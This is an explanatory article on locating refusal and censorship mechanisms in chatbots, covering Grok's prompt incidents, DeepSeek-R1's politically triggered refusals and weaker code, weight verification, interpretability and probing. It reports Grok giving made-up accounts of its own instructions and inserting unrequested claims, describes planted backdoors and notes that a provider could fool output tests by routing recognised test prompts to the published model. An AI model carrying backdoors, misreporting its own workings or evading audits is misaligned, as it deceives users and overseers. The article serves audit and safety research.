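On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* quotes a reply that gave a baseball player's statistics as requested, then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI traced the replies to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said the change was made at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that the company did not disclose how the change worked.

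Outside experts suspected that the prompt was the cause before xAI gave an explanation. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a change to the weights would have taken longer and would have affected only relevant questions, whereas Grok was ignoring what people asked. Jen Golbeck of the University of Maryland posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and Grok replied about white genocide. She observed that Grok made nearly identical points whatever the question, although chatbot output normally varies.

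This made the prompt the more likely cause but did not rule out a change to the weights. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out that faulty further training could also have made the model apply a newly learned pattern far too widely. Such a model would bring up the topic in unrelated conversations too. The speed of the episode does not rule this out, since an operator can swap in a new weight file and restore the old one within hours. Running the same weights with and without the altered prompt would settle the question, but only xAI could do that, so the attribution rests mainly on the company's word.

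Grok's own replies conflicted on whether the cause was in the prompt or the weights. According to one reply, its creators had instructed it to address the topic. Another, to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, included a supposedly "verbatim" instruction to treat the narrative as real even when the query was unrelated. Futurism reports that Tufekci warned that the model might have made this up. According to a later reply, there had been no such directive, and the cause was an over-weighted portion of the training data.

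A chatbot can copy its system prompt because that text is part of its input. It has no comparable access to its training history, its weights or the server's logs, so its answers about those are little more than plausible continuations of the conversation. Asking about secret instructions can also lead the model to invent some that fit the question. The recited text would be stronger evidence if the chatbot repeated it word for word in separate conversations where the user had not mentioned South Africa. When X briefly suspended Grok's account that August, the chatbot again gave conflicting reasons, and Musk said it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to VICE.

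The second incident began in July, when users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best kind of mango.

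The simplest explanation would have been an instruction in the system prompt, but when Willison asked Grok for its prompt, the text it returned did not mention Musk. The text included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. This evidence again comes from the chatbot itself, but it concerns text in the chatbot's input, which the chatbot can copy. A published prompt would not have been conclusive either. xAI had blamed antisemitic posts Grok made earlier that month partly on a line telling it not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, and Willison could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts.

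The effect of wording is more informative. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. He inferred that the network associates Grok 4 with xAI and xAI with Musk, and so uses Musk's views when a user asks for Grok's own. He had tried each wording only once or twice, and when another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". But xAI gave the same explanation as Willison a few days later. It also wrote in a comment in the prompt file that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that the cause was not a line in the prompt.

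In the meantime, xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt that responses must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Fixing a behaviour through the prompt does not show that the prompt caused it, because a prompt can also suppress a tendency learned in training.

The weights alone were not sufficient either. Grok 4 needed a search tool to look anything up, and its prompt opened by identifying it as Grok 4, built by xAI. A tester who ran only the weights would have seen no searches and might have concluded that the model had no problem. The tendency would have appeared only once the tools were restored, which is a good reason to go through the table row by row instead of stopping at the first.

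xAI had used a similar procedure inside the prompt itself. In a statement about the antisemitic posts that Willison (2025) reproduces, the Grok account described "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions and named three lines as the cause. Taking out one line at a time and watching whether the behaviour stops is a sound way to test a prompt. The statement gave no results from these tests, so outsiders could not judge how well they supported the conclusion.

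### CrowdStrike's "intrinsic kill switch"

DeepSeek-R1 is an open model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 contained an "intrinsic kill switch". Among public claims about a part that blocks output, this is one of the closest to the claim examined here.

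CrowdStrike's study, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), mainly tested whether politically sensitive words make R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of a system prompt, which described the client as, for example, a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by the Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. It sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, for 30,250 responses per model, and a language model graded the security of the code. With no trigger words, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

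CrowdStrike found, as a by-product of its tests, that R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike does not give the number of cases, but each version of the system prompt yielded 250 responses, so the percentage is probably based on at least that many. When R1 refused, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code. In some cases the reasoning also contained statements that the group was sensitive and that helping might be against policy, before it returned to the technical problem. The text after the marker was a single sentence of refusal.

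CrowdStrike ran the released model directly, without DeepSeek's app or API, so DeepSeek's online filters could not have caused the refusals. This is the first row of the table, and it supports the conclusion that the refusals come from the weights. CrowdStrike wrote its own system prompts, which did not ask for any refusal. It would still help to know which chat template and serving software CrowdStrike used, but anyone can read those files, and a hidden rule about the Falun Gong would be hard to miss.

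The word "switch" goes beyond this evidence because it suggests a separate part that lets the plan through and then cuts off the answer. In R1, the same network generates both the reasoning and the answer, with no handover between them. If training had often rewarded a short refusal straight after the marker, the network would have learned to raise the scores of refusal words at that position. A few attention heads could do this, or hundreds of components could each contribute a little, and the abandoned plan would look the same in both cases.

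The repeated prompts could have given a hint about the mechanism, but CrowdStrike does not report how the refusals were split among them. If R1 refused each attempt independently with probability 0.45, it would refuse all five attempts for about 2% of prompts ($0.45^5$) and none for about 5% ($0.55^5$), leaving 93% with mixed results. That pattern would suggest a shift in probabilities. If the prompt alone decided the outcome, no prompt would have mixed results, which would suggest something more like a switch. Even perfectly consistent refusals would not show that the mechanism is discrete, because a network with two redundant routes to refusal, like network C in the previous section, is just as consistent as a network with one.

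Naseh and colleagues trained a behaviour of this kind into a model's weights with very few examples and no added module. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in ten questions about Taiwan, each answered with the same stock refusal and no reasoning. The model then censored its answers to 98.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. In a related run with 30 censored examples, the effect also spread to other political topics and the model sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions, which would not be expected from a self-contained switch for Taiwan.

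### Skipped reasoning in R1 and its smaller versions

Other studies of DeepSeek found censorship that looks different from what CrowdStrike found. In the data that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 left the reasoning empty and went straight to the answer, rather than writing a plan and then abandoning it. In 97.3% of these cases the answer was a stock statement supporting the Chinese government's position, and in 2.7% it was an explicit refusal.

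Their 10,030 questions came from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that one of three Western models treated as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by construction. A second set, with 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, gives a fairer estimate. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. But when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, they found no censorship. R1 censored 99.6% of the original questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

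Whatever mechanism the weights contain, its effect depends on the language and on what the user wants done with the topic, so it does not react to the topic alone. This may also be why CrowdStrike saw long plans, since its requests were programming tasks and not political questions. The chat template is another possible explanation, because it can affect whether R1 reasons at all, as DeepSeek's usage notes acknowledge. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

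The evidence on the smaller models distilled from R1 conflicts. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's responses. Naseh and colleagues ran six of them on their 10,030 questions and found censorship in only 0.15 to 0.30% of cases. Cyberey and Evans tested three of the same models on 1,455 sensitive prompts. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75% of these prompts, compared with at most about 5% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones.

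Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Cyberey and Evans counted every response without reasoning, whereas Naseh and colleagues counted only those whose answer was also a refusal or a stock statement. But even the share of responses that both skipped the reasoning and contained a refusal phrase was 25 to 42% in Cyberey and Evans's data, about a hundred times what Naseh and colleagues found. The prompts also differed. Cyberey and Evans took theirs from collections meant to provoke Chinese models. One collection consisted of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, which matters because all three of their models descend from Qwen. Running both sets of prompts through one model with one template would probably settle the question. Until someone does, it is unsafe to conclude whether distillation passes on R1's censorship.

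Cyberey and Evans also propose that an internal direction governs the skipped reasoning. The later section on refusal discusses whether this identifies a mechanism.

### Errors from Chinese APIs

Some restrictions leave traces that a language model cannot produce. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions about Taiwan, asked in Chinese and English. For several questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned no text, only HTTP error 400, which a server sends when it rejects a request. Server software generates error codes, so something outside the weights stopped these requests.

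It is less clear what stopped the questions. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, concludes that a filter intercepted them before they reached the model, but says the study cannot fully separate the weights from the deployment. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many providers, so the filter could belong to OpenRouter, Alibaba or a host in between. It could also have acted on a finished answer. Qwen3 Max did answer other questions, calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", so the service may combine a filter with a restriction in the weights.

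Frank ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 46 models he queried through OpenRouter, eight returned too many errors to use, including several from the Qwen family. He calls this "consistent with" filtering at the API, and that caution is appropriate because overloaded or misconfigured servers also return errors. A simple control could pair each sensitive question with a neutral one of the same length and format, and send both many times at different hours. If only the sensitive questions failed, a filter would be by far the best explanation.

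### Whether the weights inspected are the weights in service

CrowdStrike's result holds for the R1 that DeepSeek released, and for DeepSeek's app only if the app runs the same weights. Three kinds of check can help determine whether the restriction is in the model or in the software around it, and some take much more work than others.

The easiest check is to compare file hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and changing a single weight gives a different string. Hashing a model of several hundred gigabytes takes minutes to hours, depending mostly on disk speed. As of 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for open models, displays the hash of each large file, so anyone can confirm that two researchers examined the same release. To check a model on a remote server, an inspector needs access of the kind the European Commission can now request,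 and has to confirm that the server loads the file it stores. Operators often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the hash completely but the behaviour only slightly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the server runs a substantially different model.

Outsiders can compare outputs instead. They run the published weights on their own machine, send the same prompts to the service, and test whether the two sets of responses could come from the same distribution. For a single rate, such as the share of refusals, the number of responses needed from each side is roughly

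$$n \approx 7.84 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To distinguish a refusal rate of 45% from one of 60%, a tester needs about 170 responses from each side. To distinguish 45% from 50%, the number is about 1,560.

Comparing whole texts uses more of the information. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, with about ten responses per prompt. Of 31 services, 11 produced output that differed detectably from that of the published weights. The main costs are the queries and a machine that can run the model, which is expensive for R1. The method is practical in 2026 for any open model but does not work for closed ones, because outsiders have no reference copy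 to compare with. A difference may come from lower precision, a hidden system prompt or other weights, and the test does not show which. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also pass by sending them to the published model and everyone else's requests to another.

Cryptographic proofs would close that gap. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then supplies, with a response, a proof that those weights produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and faking one is computationally infeasible if the underlying cryptography is secure. Producing a proof is slow, however. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports times of up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, and R1 has about fifty times as many. In 2026 the method still looks more suitable for spot checks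 on a few randomly chosen responses than for every response of a large chatbot.

Hardware attestation can replace a proof of inference and requires less computation. The processor signs a record of the software it has loaded, which can include the hash of the weights. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported the necessary secure mode since the H100 generation, with little loss of speed, but the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program that hashes the weights. A proof of inference doesn't require that trust, but it covers only the network's computation. A provider could discard a proven response and show the user a stock refusal instead, so the user has to receive the proof together with the text it covers.

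## Reading a mechanism directly from the weights

Once a tester knows which weight file a service runs, the most direct check would be to read the mechanism from that file. The weights determine what the model does on every input, including inputs nobody has tested, such as a trigger phrase that only an attacker knows. In example network A, anyone can read the refusal rule off $v = (2,0,0)$, but real language models are much harder to read.

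### Superposition and arbitrary coordinates

The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$, feature 2 has $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and feature 3 has $(-0.5, -0.87)$, so they lie 120 degrees apart. A later neuron can detect feature 1 by taking the dot product with $(1, 0)$. The result is 1 if feature 1 is present and −0.5 if one of the others is, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. This works as long as the features appear one at a time. If features 1 and 2 appear together, the neuron outputs only 0.5 instead of 1. A network can tolerate such errors because most features are absent from most texts.

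Someone reading the weights, however, now finds that the first of the two numbers helps represent all three features, and that features 2 and 3 each need both numbers. The same thing happens on a larger scale in a language model, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts and one concept involves many neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled one.

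A second obstacle is that the individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Suppose someone rotated the output of every matrix that writes to the stream and undid the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. Nearly every weight in those matrices would change, but the model's behaviour would not (leaving aside the rescaling step), so it makes little sense to interpret one of these weights on its own. The product of a matrix that reads from the stream and one that writes to it can have a meaning, because the rotation cancels out.

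### What an attention head attends to and promotes

Two such products describe an attention head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives them as

$$M_{QK} = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E, \qquad M_{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

$W_E$ holds the initial vector for each token. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ compute the head's queries, keys and values, $W_O$ writes the head's result to the residual stream, and $W_U$ converts the final vector into scores. The products $M_{QK}$ and $M_{OV}$ are tables with one row and one column per vocabulary token. Each entry of the query-key table $M_{QK}$ measures how well the row token's query matches the column token's key, and each entry of the output-value table $M_{OV}$ measures how much full attention to the column token raises the row token's score.

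In an invented example, a head's value is a single number, 2 for "bomb" and 0.1 for "bread". Each unit of that value raises the score of "Sorry" by 1.5 and lowers the score of "Sure" by 1. The output-value table then has an entry of 3 for "bomb" and "Sorry", −2 for "bomb" and "Sure", and values close to zero for "bread". Without running the model, a reader can tell that the head promotes a refusal whenever it attends to "bomb", even in the phrase "bath bomb".

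Heads in real models sometimes have roles as clear as this. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) describes one head in layer 16 whose output-value product turned an object into its broader category, and another that tended to copy the token it attended to. Researchers had mostly used such tables to confirm what other methods suggested, but *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) made them the main tool for working out what a model's heads do, with no training or test inputs. The calculation takes a few matrix products per head, so model size is hardly an obstacle.

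A more basic limitation is that the tables treat each head as if it read raw tokens, which is true only in the first layer. The layer-16 analysis gave better results when the researchers passed each token through the first MLP layer before applying the head's matrices. This limitation matters a great deal for refusal, because harmfulness is usually a property of a whole request rather than of any single token.

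Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance $\tau$ between two tokens, so each distance has its own query-key table. The middle of the product becomes $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to analyse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model in which one head attends mostly to the previous token and other heads in the same layer do so less strongly. It traced this behaviour to one part of the layer's query weights and one part of its key weights, both of which extend across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two parts from the attention scores made attention to recent tokens collapse in every head that had shown it. Someone reading one head at a time would have found a "previous-token head" and missed that the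 mechanism spans several heads.

### What safety training changed

Developers often release both a base model and a version that they trained further. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the extra training had an effect. For each matrix,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The sum is the singular value decomposition of the difference. Each term responds to activations along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Ideally, the strongest terms correspond to the behaviours that training taught.

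Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, applied this to three chat models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. The differences pointed to training on mathematical problems, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo 7B was the most useful case because its developers had published the training data, and the researchers found relevant examples in it. This is good evidence that the method can recover accurate information about a model's training.

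A singular vector still has to be translated into words. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, did this by scoring parts of the difference against every token in the vocabulary. He had planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, in copies of Gemma 3 270M. The backdoor changed web addresses ending in "test" to ones ending in "invalid". On one summary page, a row showed that the training raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean training runs did. A language model that read such pages flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the change correctly for all 40. A simple script reading the same pages did about as well, so the information on the page accounts for most of the result. In a small repeat on a 1-billion-weight model, the language model flagged all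 9 backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, studied refusal by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training, which amounts to adding $\Delta W$ for only some matrices. This method requires running the hybrid model, so it is an experiment guided by the weights. They used two pairs of models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

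| Weights copied | RealSafe-R1-7B, refusals out of 30 on three test sets | Safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, refusals out of 30 on the same sets |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

The researchers added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most effective remaining block at each step. In all six searches, they chose layers 8 to 11 first.

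These results suggest that refusal depends more on some parts of the network than on others. However, the comparison between MLP and attention weights is uneven because the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B hold about four times as many weights as its attention layers, so copying them transfers far more of the training. The blocks also interacted. In five of the six searches, adding another safety-trained block could lower the number of refusals, which would not happen if each block contributed separately. With all the MLP weights copied, the RealSafe hybrid also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the attention-only hybrid refused none.

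Researchers disagree about whether safety training leaves a distinct trace in the weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that the change lies mostly in the left null space of the earlier weights, which consists of output directions in which the original matrix produced nothing. *LoX* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a few of the strongest singular directions hold the safety update. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested whether safety has its own subspace by comparing the main directions of weight change under safety training and under harmful training. If it did, both kinds of training should act there. But in every layer of every model tested, some other pair of weight changes overlapped more. These findings may be compatible, because a change can be compact without using directions reserved for safety.

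Subtraction shows only what training changed, and better mathematics will not remove that limit. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracts refusal circuits from base models that have had no safety training, then confines safety training to the neurons in those circuits. If a base model already contains much of the refusal mechanism, most of what it contains cancels out in the difference. For instance, training that turned example network B into A would change only $v$, so the subtraction would reveal nothing about how the network tells harmful inputs from harmless ones.

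*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a tuned model describe its own weight change. Each test model had a hidden topic that it brought up after a trigger phrase. Adapters trained on the simplest weight changes also produced accurate descriptions of larger ones. This is better evidence than Grok's explanations of its own behaviour because the experimenters could score the descriptions against known answers.

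### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition needs no base model. It aims to split the weights into parts that each do one job. In its current form, it writes every weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where each part reads one direction and writes another, and $\Delta$ is whatever remains. A singular value decomposition looks similar, but it gives at most as many parts as the matrix has dimensions, all at right angles. It could never recover the three features that share two numbers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) gives superposition as a reason to look for another method, and proposes attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method trains a set of parts that add up to the original weights. For each input it estimates from gradients which parts matter most, keeps a fixed number of those, and adjusts the parts until the ones it kept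 reproduce the network's output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims, but its search takes less compute. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method uses parts of the simple form above and learns how important each one is for a given input, so nobody has to set the number of important parts in advance. It then removes random amounts of the unimportant parts and checks that the output stays the same.

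Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random removals and added a search for the most damaging ones. Their method gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token position, and runs the network with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of the $m$ values. The requirement is this strict because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 1 to the refusal score and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant parts together would discard them. The stricter test also tries removing each one alone, which changes the score, so it keeps both.

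Training the decomposition requires running the model on a lot of text, so the method doesn't strictly read the mechanism from the weights. But the tester doesn't have to guess which inputs will reveal the mechanism.

Researchers first split up toy networks with known mechanisms, so they could check their results. By 2025 researchers had applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 small, and in 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to split up a whole language model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) saved computation by splitting up only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) linked each part to a feature in the model's activations and trained it to reproduce the output of its own matrix.

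| Source | Largest model | What the method split up | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 4 layers, 67 million weights | All 24 attention and MLP matrices | 9,972 in use, about 205 needed per token |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 12 layers, 85 million weights outside the token tables | Whatever completes two lines of Python | 248 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix out of about 250 | 36,864, about 32 active at a time |

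Many of the parts have recognisable functions. In the four-layer model, one responds to forms of "to be" and another to words such as "and" and "or". The best demonstration comes from the 12-layer model, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of parts that seemed to produce these completions and swapped the directions they write to. The model then completed each line with the other abbreviation and behaved almost the same on other text. They tried only those two pairs, and the decomposition was not trained to make such swaps work.

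Cao and colleagues also split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into components, and recovered parts of a circuit that earlier researchers had found by experiment. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern expected from that circuit.

The decompositions are still rough. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their model with only the parts rated important, it predicted about as well as the original model had 12% of the way through training. They also searched for harmful ways to remove the "unimportant" parts. After 20 search steps, the removals changed the output moderately, and after 160 steps the output bore little relation to the original. Some of those parts therefore matter in combination, although the researchers argue that complete robustness to such removals would not be desirable.

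Size is another problem, since none of these studies split a whole chatbot into parts. Cao and colleagues tested parts of Qwen-3-8B by asking a language model which of five texts did not belong with a given part. It chose correctly 57% of the time for parts found by their method and 22% for parts found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method, compared with 20% for guessing. But Cao and colleagues ran the latter method themselves, on single matrices, which may not have suited it. None of the studies examined refusal.

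### Models trained to be easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron would have few connections and less opportunity to serve many features. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

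One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. The first MLP layer computes two signals. One marks any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark. The four central components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task.

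A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This circuit would be hard to find without task examples, though, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

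At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the model's predictions worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them to match the best chatbots. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

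A sparse model trained separately may work differently from an existing chatbot, so reading its weights does not establish how the chatbot refuses requests. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one on a narrow subject such as refusal, with learned translations between the two models' activations. So far they have done this for simple coding tasks in a four-layer model.

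### Why a failed search does not prove absence

Bulut's study also shows that a search can miss a backdoor. He planted the same kind of backdoor in 48 adapters and confirmed that it worked, but the reader of the weight summaries flagged none of them. It also missed all 12 models with a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. When he instead ran the two models on six ordinary tasks and gave the reader a comparison of their outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters.

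How much a negative result is worth depends on how often the method finds things that are known to be there. Suppose 10% of models from some supplier contain Bulut's main backdoor. His method misses 7 of 47 such models and passes 313 of 320 clean ones, so the chance that a model it passes is backdoored falls from 10% to about 1.7%:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.149}{0.10 \times 0.149 + 0.90 \times 0.978} \approx 0.017$$

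The method missed every backdoor in adapters, so an adapter that passes still has about a 10% chance, or slightly higher, of containing one. A report that a search "found no refusal mechanism" means little unless we know how often the search detects mechanisms of that kind in the same kind of model.

Searches also cover less than they seem to. In three of Bulut's development models, the 16 strongest singular directions of an MLP matrix typically held only 15 to 19% of the squared size of the change. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method may miss one of several mechanisms for the same task, because the others are enough to reproduce the output. Without a proof that covers every possible input, a tester can report only that a stated method did not find a stated kind of mechanism.

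*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately plant a behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Those assumptions are unproven. The late-2026 advances in algorithms and code-breaking have not publicly overturned the general assumption that some problems have no efficient solution, but breaking a particular cryptographic scheme would remove the protection of any backdoor built on it.

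This protection does not extend to every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, an auditor with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Attackers cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. The 2022 construction avoids this limit by hiding its secret in the random numbers used for training. Kaneko's result also assumes that the auditor has examples of the trigger, which auditors rarely have before they know whether a model has a backdoor.

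## Probing, which tests whether information is present

Searching the weights can be inconclusive, so researchers more often work with activations, which they can record for any input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations. It tests the second claim on the ladder, that information such as whether a request is harmful is present somewhere in the network.

### How to build a probe

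The tester collects inputs and labels them, for example 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The network processes each request, and the tester saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The last token is a common choice because attention can bring information there from the whole request. Each request is now a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results, and a positive total counts as "harmful". Ridge regression is one way to find the coefficients:

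$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the activations for one request, $y$ holds the labels (1 for harmful, −1 for harmless), and $w$ holds the coefficients. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large coefficients, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental details. Finally, the tester runs the probe on requests not used to fit it.

The choice of training examples can matter more than the choice of layer or token. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for deception, using statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They tried only three layers, so the layer may matter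 more than this suggests. The data split also matters, because a random split puts similar requests in both the training and test sets. Holding out a whole topic or data set tests whether the probe has learned something more general.

The three example networks show that even a perfect probe can miss whether a network refuses. In A, B and C, the harmful request produces activations $(1,0,1)$ and the harmless one $(0,1,0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the ridge formula gives $w = (1/3, -1/2, 1/3)$, and the totals are 2/3 for the harmful request and −1/2 for the harmless one. B never refuses, but its probe is identical to the other two because $v$ acts only after the activations that the probe reads.

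A second problem in this example is that the probe can fit any labels, because it has three coefficients and only two training examples. If the tester swaps the two labels by mistake, every coefficient changes sign and the probe still gets both examples right.

### Perfect scores on random labels

Frank, whose refusal counts for Qwen models appear earlier, found the same problem in real models. Half of his 48 prompts concerned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Hong Kong, and the other half were matched controls. The probes read the model's activations at the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B. In all nine models, they classified the training prompts with 100% accuracy at every layer he tested.

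Probes for food versus technology, with eight prompts on each side, also scored 100%. After Frank randomly shuffled the labels on the political prompts, probes still scored 100% at every layer he tested in Qwen3-8B from the third onwards. This is possible because fitting 48 labels exactly means solving 48 equations, $Xw = y$, with 4,096 unknowns. If the 48 activation vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for every possible $y$, and a small ridge penalty usually leaves the signs correct. Training accuracy in this setting is therefore no evidence about what the model represents.

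Held-out accuracy is more informative. Frank split the prompts into six parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other five. Accuracy was 73 to 100% across eight models with the true labels, and about 50%, or chance, with shuffled labels. In a stricter test he held out one political topic at a time, and accuracy at each model's best layer was 93.8 to 100%. A probe trained without any prompts about Tibet can thus recognise one from what it shares with the other topics.

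It is less certain what they share. If most of the controls concerned other countries, a probe that detected China as a subject would do as well as one that detected political sensitivity. The held-out topics also contained few examples, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4 when averaged over a band of layers fixed in advance.

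Even so, the probes found the information in models that do very different things with it. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, compares the held-out scores with how the same models answered sensitive questions in Chinese:

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Most common kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | Propaganda (78%) |
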